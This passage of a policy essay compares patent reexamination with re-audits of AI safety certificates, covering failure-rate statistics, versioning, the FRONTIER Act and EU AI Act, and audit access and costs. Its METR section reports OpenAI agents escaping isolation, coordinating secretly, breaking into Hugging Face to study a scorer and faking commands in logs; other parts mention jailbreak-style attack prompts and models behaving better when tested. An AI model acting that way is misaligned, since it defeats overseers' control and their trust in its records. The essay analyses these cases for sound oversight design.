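| 10% | 59% | 40% |
| 20% | 76% | 60% |

A rival rate of 0.4 percent favours the critic most, because it exactly matches the critic's own result. The starting doubt matters even more, and nobody can measure it without re-auditing a random sample of findings. Two fair-minded officials could therefore disagree about whether the same four answers pass the middle or the highest threshold. They would be less likely to disagree about the lowest, which is a practical reason to use it.

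The developer might reply that the critic should combine the two tests, but the combined results would not have justified the certificate. Four harmful answers in 4,000 prompts is a rate of 0.1 percent, exactly the certified limit. With four harmful answers, the auditor would have needed roughly 9,150 prompts to certify that limit at the usual 95 percent confidence.

Combining the tests also hides how much their results differ. The critic ran a quarter of the 4,000 prompts but got all four harmful answers. If both tests had measured the same thing, the chance of that would be about (1/4)⁴, or 0.4 percent, whatever the model's true failure rate. Most likely the prompts, the scoring or the version of the model differed between the tests.

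The disagreement helps explain what the starting doubt of 5 percent means. A model that failed 0.4 percent of the time would get through 3,000 representative prompts without a harmful answer only about six times in a million, so bad luck is very unlikely to be the reason for a mistaken certificate. The 5 percent must therefore be the chance that the auditor's test was flawed, for example because its prompts didn't resemble what real users type. The critic's test may be the flawed one instead. If the critic counted vague or useless answers as harmful, the likelihood ratio of 12.8 and the resulting 40 percent are both too high.

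### Selected batches and attack prompts

The calculation assumes that the critic ran one batch and would have reported any result. Suppose the critic instead ran 20 batches of 1,000 and reported only the worst. If the model's true rate is 0.1 percent, which meets its limit, each batch has a 98.1 percent chance of containing fewer than four harmful answers. The chance that at least one of the 20 contains four or more is 1 − 0.981²⁰, or about 32 percent, compared with about 2 percent for a single batch.

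The other 19 batches could reverse the conclusion. If the model really failed 0.4 percent of the time, the worst of 20 batches would contain four or fewer harmful answers only about once in 10,000 attempts. The full set of results would be strong evidence for the certificate, even though the one batch in the request counts against it. A re-audit body should require every requester to submit a log of all the tests they ran on the same question, including the ones that found nothing.

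A log would not solve the whole problem, because selection can happen without anyone hiding anything. Twenty researchers might each run one batch, and the 19 with unremarkable results would have no reason to file. The one who did file could submit a complete and honest log. The re-audit body therefore has to draw new prompts and repeat the test itself. A patent examiner doesn't have this problem, because a 1952 patent that describes the mug still describes it no matter how many other documents the requester read first.

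If the critic used attack prompts, which include a string of characters designed to defeat the model's safeguards, four failures in 1,000 would reveal almost nothing about how often the model fails when people simply ask. Suppose the certificate covers the average over all toxic gas requests from real users, 1 request in 10,000 uses the attack, and the attack works half the time. The attack would then add 0.005 percentage points to the failure rate. That is a twentieth of what the certificate allows, and no reasonable auditor would think it important.

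The same attack could become important later if someone posted it on a popular forum. If 1 request in 100 then used it, the failure rate would rise to at least 0.5 percent, five times the limit. The critic would need evidence of how many people were using the attack, which the developer is more likely to have. If the certificate covered determined attackers, the critic would not need that evidence, because the attack prompts would test the certificate directly. When requesting a re-audit, the critic should therefore state which safety claim they dispute and explain why the test prompts are a fair sample of the use that the claim covers.

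### Why the stakes matter

The patent office applies the same threshold to a patent on a crustless sandwich as to one on a valuable drug. A fixed threshold would be harder to defend for AI systems, because the harm from a mistaken audit finding could range from a rude answer to many deaths.

Suppose a re-audit costs $400,000, the value of the computing credits that METR used to investigate OpenAI's agents. Suppose too that it would certainly catch a mistaken finding and that the developer would then fix the fault. The re-audit is worth its cost if the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the loss the re-audit would prevent, is more than $400,000. If the probability is 40 percent, the loss would have to exceed $1 million, and if it is 5 percent, $8 million. If the re-audit caught only half of all mistakes, the loss would have to be twice as large in each case.

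The loss in this calculation is the average cost of a mistaken finding, including the many that would never hurt anyone. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at a loss of $1 billion. If a mistaken finding had a 1 percent chance of leading to a disaster of that size, the average loss would be $10 million, and a doubt of 4 percent would be enough to justify the re-audit. The starting doubt is already 5 percent, so some findings justify a re-audit before anyone files a request.

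That is a good reason to re-audit the most dangerous systems routinely, but it would make a poor rule for deciding requests. Requesters would compete to describe the worst disaster, and nobody could check their estimates of how likely it was. A law could instead set two or three fixed levels of harm and require the auditor to assign each safety claim to one when issuing the certificate. Reopening a claim about toxic gas might then require only a substantial new question, while reopening a claim about offensive jokes might require evidence that the claim was more likely than not false.

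A low threshold is also easier to defend when the re-audit body can run a cheap check before paying for a full re-audit. At the price assumed earlier for the critic's tests, another 1,000 answers would cost about $5, plus the time to score them. If the body drew its own prompts and got another four harmful answers, the doubt would rise from 40 percent to about 90 percent, enough to pass even the highest threshold. If it got none, the doubt would fall to about 3 percent.

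## What fails to transfer when the product and its maker keep changing?

A patent examiner who reopens a case knows which text to review, and that text changes only if the owner amends it on the record. A deployed AI system can change from one week to the next, several companies may share control of it, and its safety depends partly on what other people do with it. Re-audits could handle most of these problems if each finding named the version and setup it covered and expired after a few months, and if challenges carried over to the next version. These measures would work best for a model that runs on its developer's own computers and would help much less with one whose weights anyone can download.

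### What exactly did the auditor certify?

The chat model's certificate covers something harder to define than the wording of a patent claim. How the model answers a question about toxic gas depends on its weights, the standing instructions the developer adds to each conversation, tools such as web search, the filters that check its answers, and who is using it and for what. The developer can change most of these in an afternoon without changing the product's name. If the developer has added web search since the audit, the critic who gets four harmful answers in 1,000 has tested a different system from the auditor, and both results may be correct.

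Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not clearly define the system and deployment it covered. Its main claim concerned "AI model X in deployment Y". According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the document did not specify whether X meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools and safeguards. Nor did it specify how many copies would run, how far they could act without human approval, or what would happen after an update. Y was "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search.

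The reviewers think such gaps reflect the state of the field more than any fault specific to DeepMind. But a claim this loose is hard to refute, because the developer can say that almost any failure happened in a system the claim did not cover.

Changing a single line of the setup can greatly change the outcome. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had three AI agents play a game in which they must jointly contribute enough resources to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them are eliminated. Chen kept the agents and the task the same and changed only that rule, over 33,924 games with seven models. For every model, the average share of agents eliminated differed by 22 to 58 percentage points between its safest and most dangerous rules.

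The safest rule also varied with the model. Eliminating the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9 percent of its agents that way, and worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58 percent. In a one-round version with GPT-5.1, naming the agent that would bear the loss raised the rate at which the others sacrificed it from 22 to 81 percent, although the payoffs were identical. These games are artificial, and no real product works quite like them, but the differences are large enough that an audit finding is missing something important if it doesn't describe the setup.

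The obvious fix is to tie each finding to a version and a configuration. The certificate might cover version 3.1 of the chat model, with web search off, the output filter on and the standing instructions of 4 March, for adults using the chat window. Chen proposes something similar, a provisional approval for a range of rules with a given model in a given context, with a duty to monitor the result. Such a claim is much closer to a patent claim because a critic can tell what would contradict it.

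Someone also has to keep a copy of what the auditor tested. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both the developer and the IVO to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. It does not expressly require either to keep the model. If the developer deletes version 3.1, a re-auditor can read about the original test but cannot repeat it.

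Deployers have even less control, since they may not know when their supplier changes a model. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. They describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. Across 200 invented bids, the person and the model were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two people. That gap is less than half a bid, so it is weak evidence that the new arrangement is better. The result also applies only to the version of GPT-4o used in the pilot, and the government does not decide when OpenAI updates or retires that version.

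### Which changes need a new assessment?

If every change ended a finding, no finding would last more than a week for a developer that adjusted its filters weekly. Lawmakers have dealt with this by counting only a "substantial modification", a term they define in different ways.

The July amendments did not change the EU's definition of a substantial modification, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. A change to a system already on sale or in use is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and has planned and assessed a retraining every quarter, the retraining would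 not count. A customer that rebuilt the tool to choose which employees to dismiss would probably have made a substantial modification.

This rewards providers for planning ahead but also tempts them to describe their plans so broadly that nothing counts as unforeseen. IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange documents, lists guidelines on substantial modification among those being prepared. How many changes the definition covers will depend on how specific a plan those guidelines require.

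The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial change covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the change "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a report on the model, including the results of any such assessment, by the day it deploys the change. The definition is close to circular, since a developer that sees no need for an assessment can conclude that the change was not substantial. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write proper criteria.

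The bill does not clearly cover retraining. The definition concerns how a developer deploys a model, not how it trains one, although the bill elsewhere uses "substantial modification" for further training. A retrained model might instead count as "new", which would trigger the same report, but the bill does not define "new".

Neither definition applies when the world changes around an unchanged system, as when a newly published attack raises the chat model's failure rate. The FRONTIER Act would leave that case to the IVO's supplemental reports.

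A run of small changes can also add up to a large one. If each update raises the failure rate by 20 percent, which nobody considers substantial, the rate doubles after four updates. For systems that keep evolving, Lee and colleagues propose that the developer should have to support a new claim after each update, namely that the system "remains acceptably safe". The evidence would include a formal procedure for approving changes, tests showing no significant decline from the previous version, and live measurements that stay within limits set in advance.

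Comparing a new version with its predecessor is a weak test when failures are rare. If the old version gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the new one would have to give at least five before a standard statistical test called it worse. A new version that failed on average once in 500 prompts, twice the certified limit, would give five or more only about 5 percent of the time. The developer should therefore test each version against the certified limit itself, which takes a larger sample but also detects slow decline across versions.

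### A model can disappear before the review ends

DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for "immediate successors" of the model for four months. The median patent reexamination takes more than four times as long. The reviewers considered even the four-month limit informal, because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. Planning ahead, understanding its own situation and guessing what other people believe would all help a model deceive its developer, and the safety case relies on the model lacking these abilities. But they also make the model a better product, so the developer is working to add them.

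The reviewers want a safety case to state when it stops holding, in terms of the model's version, its setting and its level of ability. They also want it to list events that require a fresh evaluation, such as an update, a jump in ability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. They warn that without such conditions, even a well-built case "degrades silently".

A developer could end any re-audit challenge by releasing a new version. Suppose a critic requests a re-audit of version 3.1, and three months later the developer replaces it with 3.2. If the request lapses, the critic has to start again to find out whether 3.2 has the same fault. If the re-audit of 3.1 continues, it may end in a ruling on a model that no one uses.

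A better rule would carry the challenge over to any successor until the developer shows that the fault is gone. For the one-in-1,000 certificate, the test would need about 3,000 answers from the new version. These would cost $15 at the price assumed earlier for the critic's tests, and someone would have to score them. The prompts would have to be new, because the developer could have trained version 3.2 to refuse the critic's exact wording. Repeating an investigation like METR's every month, at $400,000 of computing each time, would cost $4.8 million a year, so a re-audit body would have to save such investigations for major changes.

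The FRONTIER Act would extend restrictions on a model to its descendants, but only in emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to any model made by altering the original's weights, whether by fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model, so a developer could not escape it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The order would also cover later models trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings.

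A re-audit law could borrow this list of descendants but should attach a milder consequence to it. Descent from a faulty model is good reason to suspect that a new model shares the fault, but it doesn't prove it, so a challenge should require the developer to test the new model rather than withdraw it. Favourable findings should not pass down in the same way, because Chen's games show how differently two models can behave under the same rule. A developer that wants a certificate for version 3.2 can pay to have that version tested.

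Even this rule would miss some harm that passes from one model to the next. The DeepMind reviewers describe how a model used inside a company could weaken the company's safety systems, through sabotage or because staff relied on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. Tests of either model alone might reveal no problem. The re-auditor would also have to check whether the safeguards around the model still worked as they did when the auditor wrote the original finding.

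### Who has to answer, and who can fix the fault?

A patent names its inventors and has an owner who answers for it, but an AI product often has no such person. Suppose a tutoring company fine-tunes a developer's certified chat model into a chemistry tutor, and a school puts the tutor into its homework app. The tutor then gives a pupil instructions for making a toxic gas. The developer replies that its own version refuses such requests, the tutoring company says it only taught the model chemistry, and the school cannot alter the model.

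The ability to fix the fault depends on where it lies.

| Source of the fault | Who can fix it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model the developer hosts | The developer | A deployer can add a filter or change supplier |
| Fine-tuning by another company | That company | The developer can stop offering fine-tuning |
| Instructions, tools or setting | Usually the deployer | The developer can switch off a tool or drop the customer |
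| Weights that anyone can download | Each holder, for its own copy | The developer can publish a corrected model but cannot change existing copies |

A requester can seldom tell which row applies, so a request should not fail because the requester guessed wrong. The law could require whoever holds the safety finding to respond first and bring in the other companies. The re-auditor could then put the same prompts to the original model and the modified one. If the original gives no harmful answers in 3,000 and the tutor gives 12, the developer has a strong case that the fault arose further down the chain. The weakness of this rule is that a developer would spend time defending itself against other companies' mistakes, though a quick comparison like this one would often end its part in the case early.

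According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act. The deployer is usually the one that can undo its change, but it may not have the original test results or access to the weights, so it would still need the first provider's help.

The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to give the government three named contacts, one of them responsible for receiving inquiries under the Act, and to file again by the date it transferred ownership of a frontier model. These filings would resemble an up-to-date record of patent ownership. But the public list of developers would omit the contacts' details, and most fine-tuners and deployers would not be on it. The duty starts with developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million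 and spent at least $1 billion on AI.

Downloadable weights are the hardest case. The EU's AI Act defines a recall as a measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it, and no developer can do any of these to copies on thousands of private machines. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would apply to modified models, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. Someone who downloaded the weights and fine-tunes them alone seems to fall outside that list.

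A re-audit of a model whose weights have been released could still warn the companies that use it, but it could not make anyone repair the copies. The developer has full control only before release. The FRONTIER Act gives releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, and a thorough assessment would probably do the most good at that point.

### Right when issued, wrong a year later

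The answer to whether the mug was new when its inventor applied for a patent never changes, but a safety finding is a forecast. It can be right when the auditor signs it and wrong a year later because attackers have improved, users have found new purposes for the model, or a deployer has connected it to other AI agents.

A re-audit therefore has to decide both whether the evidence justified the finding at the time and whether the finding still holds, which for a patent are the same question. If the original test was sound but a new attack has since spread, the finding should be withdrawn without blaming the auditor. If the auditor scored the answers carelessly but the developer has since improved the model, the system may deserve to stay in use even though the auditor should be investigated. Separate rulings would matter most under a law like the FRONTIER Act, where an IVO could lose its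 licence because models it had verified fell short.

The test for what counts as "new" must also cover events after the audit. The FRONTIER Act does this for emergency orders. If the Secretary has already refused to lift an order, the Secretary may reject the developer's second application without further review unless it rests largely on facts that arose later or were not reasonably available before. This is close to the patent office's requirement of a substantial new question, except that facts can qualify simply by being recent.

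Few published safety cases include a way to detect when they have gone out of date. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of how to build such cases and found that at most 11 (10 percent) linked their claims to monitoring after deployment and to decisions about how to act on the results. Many also failed to state how recent or repeatable their evidence was. The researchers collected the studies in August 2025, and several were not specifically about AI. Companies may do better in private, but an outsider who relies on a published safety case usually cannot tell whether it still holds.

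An expiry date would limit the harm from findings that have become false. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that some change makes a finding false. The chance that it has become false after *n* months is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 19 percent after four months, 26 percent after six and 60 percent after 18. A customer willing to accept a risk of about one in five would want findings to expire after four months.

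The 5 percent figure is invented, and the true rate is surely lower for a stable tool that ranks job applicants than for a chat product that changes weekly. A regulator could estimate the rate by re-auditing a random sample of older findings. The FRONTIER Act's drafters chose short periods without such data. A final emergency order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time, and favourable assessments would need a new report at least every six months.

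With short expiry dates, an auditor who has to renew a finding three times a year may start copying the previous report, including its mistakes. The law could reduce this risk by forbidding renewal until the auditor has answered in writing any request that raised a substantial new question about the old finding.

### Patents change too

A sceptic could object that this contrast makes patents sound more fixed than they are. Owners amend their claims during reexamination. The patent office can correct the list of inventors if a name was left out or wrongly added. Owners sell patents, sometimes during a dispute, and the buyer takes over the defence. Two courts may read the same wording differently. Reexamination has coped with all of this for more than 40 years, so perhaps it could also cope with a changing AI system.

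The objection is right that change alone does not make the procedure unworkable. However, the patent office examines an amendment to a patent before it takes effect and publishes the result. In reexamination, an amendment can only narrow the patent's scope or leave it the same. Buyers also have good reason to record the purchase of a patent with the office, since an unrecorded purchase may not hold against a later buyer. A developer can change an AI system without telling anyone, and the change can make the system more dangerous.

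A public register, which the patent system already uses, could fix this. For each certified system, the developer could record every new version, the finding that covers it, the company responsible for it, and the date of each change to its instructions, tools or filters. The critic could then check whether the certificate applied to the version that gave the harmful answers, and would know which company to send them to.

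Developers would object that a detailed record of their safeguards would help attackers and rivals, so the register could publish only a version number, a date and a digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from a file but that does not reveal its contents. If the developer later gave the re-auditor a version other than the one the critic had tested, the fingerprints would not match. Companies that want to keep their certificates would have a reason to maintain such a record, but people who have downloaded a model's weights and hold no certificate would not.

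## How would the re-audit be run, and what happens to the system meanwhile?

A re-auditor would have to repeat tests on a working system, which a patent examiner never does. It would probably be best for a public body to choose a second auditor, pay it from a common fund, and give it about two months to reach a decision. A patent stays fully in force while the office reexamines it, and most disputed AI systems could likewise stay in use. But if the possible harm is severe and a second tester has already confirmed the fault, the developer should have to block the disputed use until the decision.

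### Reading a document and repeating a test

An examiner can compare the 1952 patent with the mug claim by reading them, but a re-auditor checking whether a model gives four harmful answers in 1,000 prompts has to send new prompts to the right version of the model. The re-auditor may also need records that only the developer holds. If the model explains how to make a toxic gas, the re-auditor can't publish that answer as proof. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it does with customers, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

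Some disputes can still be settled from documents alone. The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examined the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had labelled its support for this premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found from the published text that it contained no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short analogy with human employees. They could not see the company's own hazard analysis, if it had one, so they had to estimate how much rigour the case required. A re-audit body could save money by first settling faults in the argument on paper, then testing only what remains.

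### Who decides

The original auditor could start soonest because it already knows the system and has the developer's trust, but it also has the most to lose from admitting a mistake. The patent office avoids part of this problem by giving reexaminations to a specialist unit, though that unit still belongs to the office that granted the patent.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary can try to reproduce an earlier finding by ordering the developer to obtain a new assessment or ordering a licensed IVO to write one. Nothing in the bill prevents the IVO that made the original mistake from writing the new assessment.

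Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that has inspected the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. One inspection method they suggest is having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access the first had. That would suit a re-audit, but there may not be enough auditors. In January 2026 they estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on assessing frontier AI safety in specialist non-profits and government institutes. In such a small field, the second auditor may hope to win the same developer's next contract, so the public body should choose the second auditor. The first auditor should hand over its prompts, scores and notes and answer questions about them.

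### How much access

Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much an auditor sees and how much it has to trust the company. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Sends prompts to several versions, can switch safety filters on and off, sees some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
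| 2, moderate | Adds training and test records, full safety cases and interviews across the company | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Adds the model's weights and the right to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Adds tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

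Auditors can already work at the first level. The paper forecast that the second would become feasible by mid-2026 and the third and fourth in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began quickly.

The dispute over the one-in-1,000 certificate needs only part of the first level, because the re-auditor can settle it by sending prompts and reading answers. A challenge to a safety case like Google DeepMind's would need the second, because the best evidence is in internal documents. The re-auditor should generally get at least as much access as the original auditor had. Otherwise the developer could dismiss any disagreement by saying the re-auditor saw less.

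The arrangements for access have to protect both sides' secrets. To protect the developer's, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored laptops, under legal penalties for leaks. To keep the developer from training the model on the re-auditor's prompts, they recommend test environments that the developer cannot observe. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

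A developer might refuse to cooperate with a re-audit. The FRONTIER Act would fine it up to $1 million a day for withholding what an IVO reasonably needs, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal. In a re-audit, that could mean the original finding lapses, which would give the developer a reason to cooperate even if the fine would not deter it.

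### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the largest public example of outsiders reconstructing what AI agents did inside a developer's systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

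METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve by the permitted route. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed a scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

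Anyone who relies on a developer's logs could be misled by them. METR found that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent records contained faked commands, where the record showed one command but the agent had run another. These cases were small, obvious trials, but METR could not rule out subtler ones because a good enough fake would leave no trace.

The planned two days would have produced a worse report. On the first visit, the investigators worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, and they mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project. They learned only on their third visit, when they had a much larger set of records, that it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers. To check whether their records were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their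 records covered the agents that wrote well over 95 percent of the messages.

METR reports several limits on its investigation. OpenAI defined the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or whether the planned fixes were adequate. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could read what it had done but could not test it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

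The most serious weakness was in how the three investigators read the records. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under an innocent description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive.

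TNW reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the effort a "slop-vestigation", and that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the use of flawed tools to make up for far too little human time. They have a point, although three people could not have read that much in a year, let alone six days. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from the stored messages. The account of why the agents joined in relies more on excerpts that GPT-5.6 Sol selected, so it is less reliable.

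All of this depended on OpenAI's consent. Platformer points out that the company chose to admit the researchers and did not have to publish so much. In a re-audit, the developer must not be able to withdraw access or choose the questions. Rules on editing also need to be firmer, because OpenAI's comments led METR to change the structure, emphasis and tone of its report as well as to correct errors. A re-audit law should allow developers no more than METR allowed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in an earlier report on them. Those companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

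### Who pays

METR took no fee, but its free credits were worth $400,000, which is within the estimated price range of a whole first-level audit. Few requesters could pay that much, and a developer that pays should not also choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works.

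A levy looks practical at this scale. Twenty re-audits a year at $450,000 each would cost $9 million, or $1.8 million per developer if five shared it equally. The FRONTIER Act would require only developers with revenue above $5 billion over three years to hire an IVO, so even the smallest of them would pay about 0.1 percent of its annual revenue. Developers could still provide free use of their models, as OpenAI did, as long as the law fixed the amount and they could not cut it off when the results looked bad.

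### Fixing the test in advance

Both sides will argue about the result, so the re-auditor should decide before testing what counts as passing. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, known as pre-registration, because it stops anyone from choosing the standard after seeing the data. For the chat model, the plan would state which prompts are eligible, how many the re-auditor will send, what counts as a harmful answer, and how many harmful answers the model can give and still keep its certificate.

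The number of prompts strongly affects a developer's chance of passing the re-audit with a safe model. Repeating the original test, with about 3,000 prompts and no harmful answers allowed, would be cheap, but a model that failed once in 2,000 attempts, half the certified limit, would pass only 22 percent of the time. With 17,000 prompts and up to ten harmful answers allowed, the same model would pass about 76 percent of the time. A model exactly at the certified limit would pass only about 5 percent of the time under either plan.

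At the price assumed earlier, 17,000 answers would cost $85. Scoring them by hand would cost far more, because at one minute per answer it would take a person 283 hours. Software would have to do most of the scoring, and a chemist would check every answer it flagged and a random sample of the rest.

### What the requester sees and when the developer replies

The public can read the whole file of a patent reexamination, but a re-audit file might contain working instructions for making a toxic gas, the design of the developer's filters and the unused prompts for the next test. Brundage and colleagues note that in biology even the questions and answer keys may be too dangerous to publish.

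To defend the original evidence, the critic needs to see only the test plan, the developer's objections to the critic's own prompts and scoring, and the number of harmful answers in the new test. If an objection depends on secret material, a cleared expert could read the material for the critic and report whether the objection holds up. The re-auditor should also follow METR's practice of stating at the top of the public report whether the developer removed anything important.

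Once a re-audit is ordered, the developer should have two chances to reply. It should be able to comment on the test plan, in case the plan names the wrong version or counts harmless chemistry as harmful, and later on the draft report. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct errors and add context at set points like these, and would put their objections on record with the auditor's answers. The critic should get the same two chances, because if only the developer could comment on the draft, it would have the same advantage as a patent owner in reexamination.

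### A deadline of about two months

A re-audit has to be much faster than the median patent reexamination, which takes 18.9 months. METR published its report four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, and first-level audits take a few weeks to a few months. If the re-auditor can settle the dispute by sending prompts, a reasonable timetable might allow one week for comments on the plan, four for testing and scoring, one for comments on the draft and two for the decision.

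Larger cases would need more time, and METR's return visits show why the re-auditor should be able to extend the deadline when important records arrive late. The finding should lapse at the original deadline if the developer causes the delay, but it should stand if the re-auditor does, since the developer has then done nothing wrong. The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for the extra assessments that the Under Secretary can order.

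### Why a patent stays in force

Leaving the patent in force protects owners from losing part of a limited term to a challenge that may fail. But competitors may pay royalties on an invalid patent or stay out of the market for another year or two. That is unfair to them, but the harm is mostly financial.

Competitors get some protection through intervening rights when a reexamination ends. Section 252 of the patent statute sets out these rights, and section 307 extends them to reexamination. Suppose the mug patent's owner saves it by narrowing the claim to magnetic lids, and a second firm already has 5,000 magnetic-lid mugs in a warehouse. The firm may sell them without paying, as long as no surviving original claim covers them. If it has also built a production line, a court may let it keep making the mugs on terms the court considers fair. The firm gets this protection because it could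 reasonably have judged the original claim invalid and had no way to know what the new one would cover.

Customers who rely on a safety finding deserve similar protection, but only for what they have already done. A school that bought the chat model because of its certificate should not be penalized for doing so, but it should not gain a right to keep using the model. Continued use of a faulty model can injure people who never heard of the certificate, whereas the patent owner loses some royalties when the second firm sells its old mugs.

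### When the system should not carry on as before

Whether to restrict a system during the re-audit depends on how likely the fault is, how much harm it could do in two months and how much the restriction would cost. Suppose a fault in the chat model would cause an average of $1 million of harm over those two months. A filter that refused every question about toxic gases would cost $100,000, mostly by frustrating chemistry students and safety officers, while suspending the model would cost $30 million.

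If there is a 5 percent chance that the certificate is wrong, the expected harm is $50,000, and even the filter isn't worth its cost. If a second tester reproduces the critic's result and that chance rises to 90 percent, the expected harm is $900,000. The filter is clearly worth its cost at that point, but suspension is still far too expensive. These figures are invented, and they treat injuries as if money could make up for them. A regulator that gave extra weight to deaths would act sooner.

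The measures could therefore grow stricter as the evidence improves.

| Measure | When it might apply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the disputed version and its logs | As soon as the developer learns of the request | Storage costs, and users' conversations stay on file longer |
| Mark the finding "under review" in a public register | When the re-audit begins | May alarm customers over a fault that does not exist |
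| Block the disputed use | When a second tester confirms a severe fault | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Limit the system to vetted customers | When blocking the use fails | Most customers lose access |
| Suspend the system | When a catastrophe is imminent | Everyone loses access |

The first step is to preserve the evidence, because it can be lost. Some of METR's records had gaps where an agent's computing environment had reset and erased its recent history.

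### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could impose the strictest of these measures through emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks. An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, or only while a particular safeguard is missing, so the Secretary could require a filter instead of a shutdown.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement. The Secretary would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. If the Secretary served the order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Without a final order by 15 April, the restriction would lapse.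 A final order issued that day would last until 14 July unless the Secretary renewed it.

The developer could apply at any time to have the order ended, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The developer could also challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

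These protections for developers are careful, but outsiders have nothing comparable. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the critic could not apply for an order. Congress would be told of a provisional order within three days. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, only final ones, so customers might not learn for six weeks that the government considered a model they used dangerous.

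The threshold is also very high, because the toxic gas failure would count only if it met the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. An IVO's assessments also exclude lesser dangers. If the risk was catastrophic but not imminent, an IVO could recommend a filter, and the developer would have to report what it planned to do. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendation, though the Under Secretary's regulations could make some fixes compulsory. A re-audit body with power to order a filter during its review would fill both gaps.

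Congress would have to draft that power carefully. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to the bill's section on those orders. If a re-audit law did not refer to that section, the re-audit body could restrict models over lesser dangers but not over imminent catastrophic ones.

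### Confirmed, narrowed or cancelled

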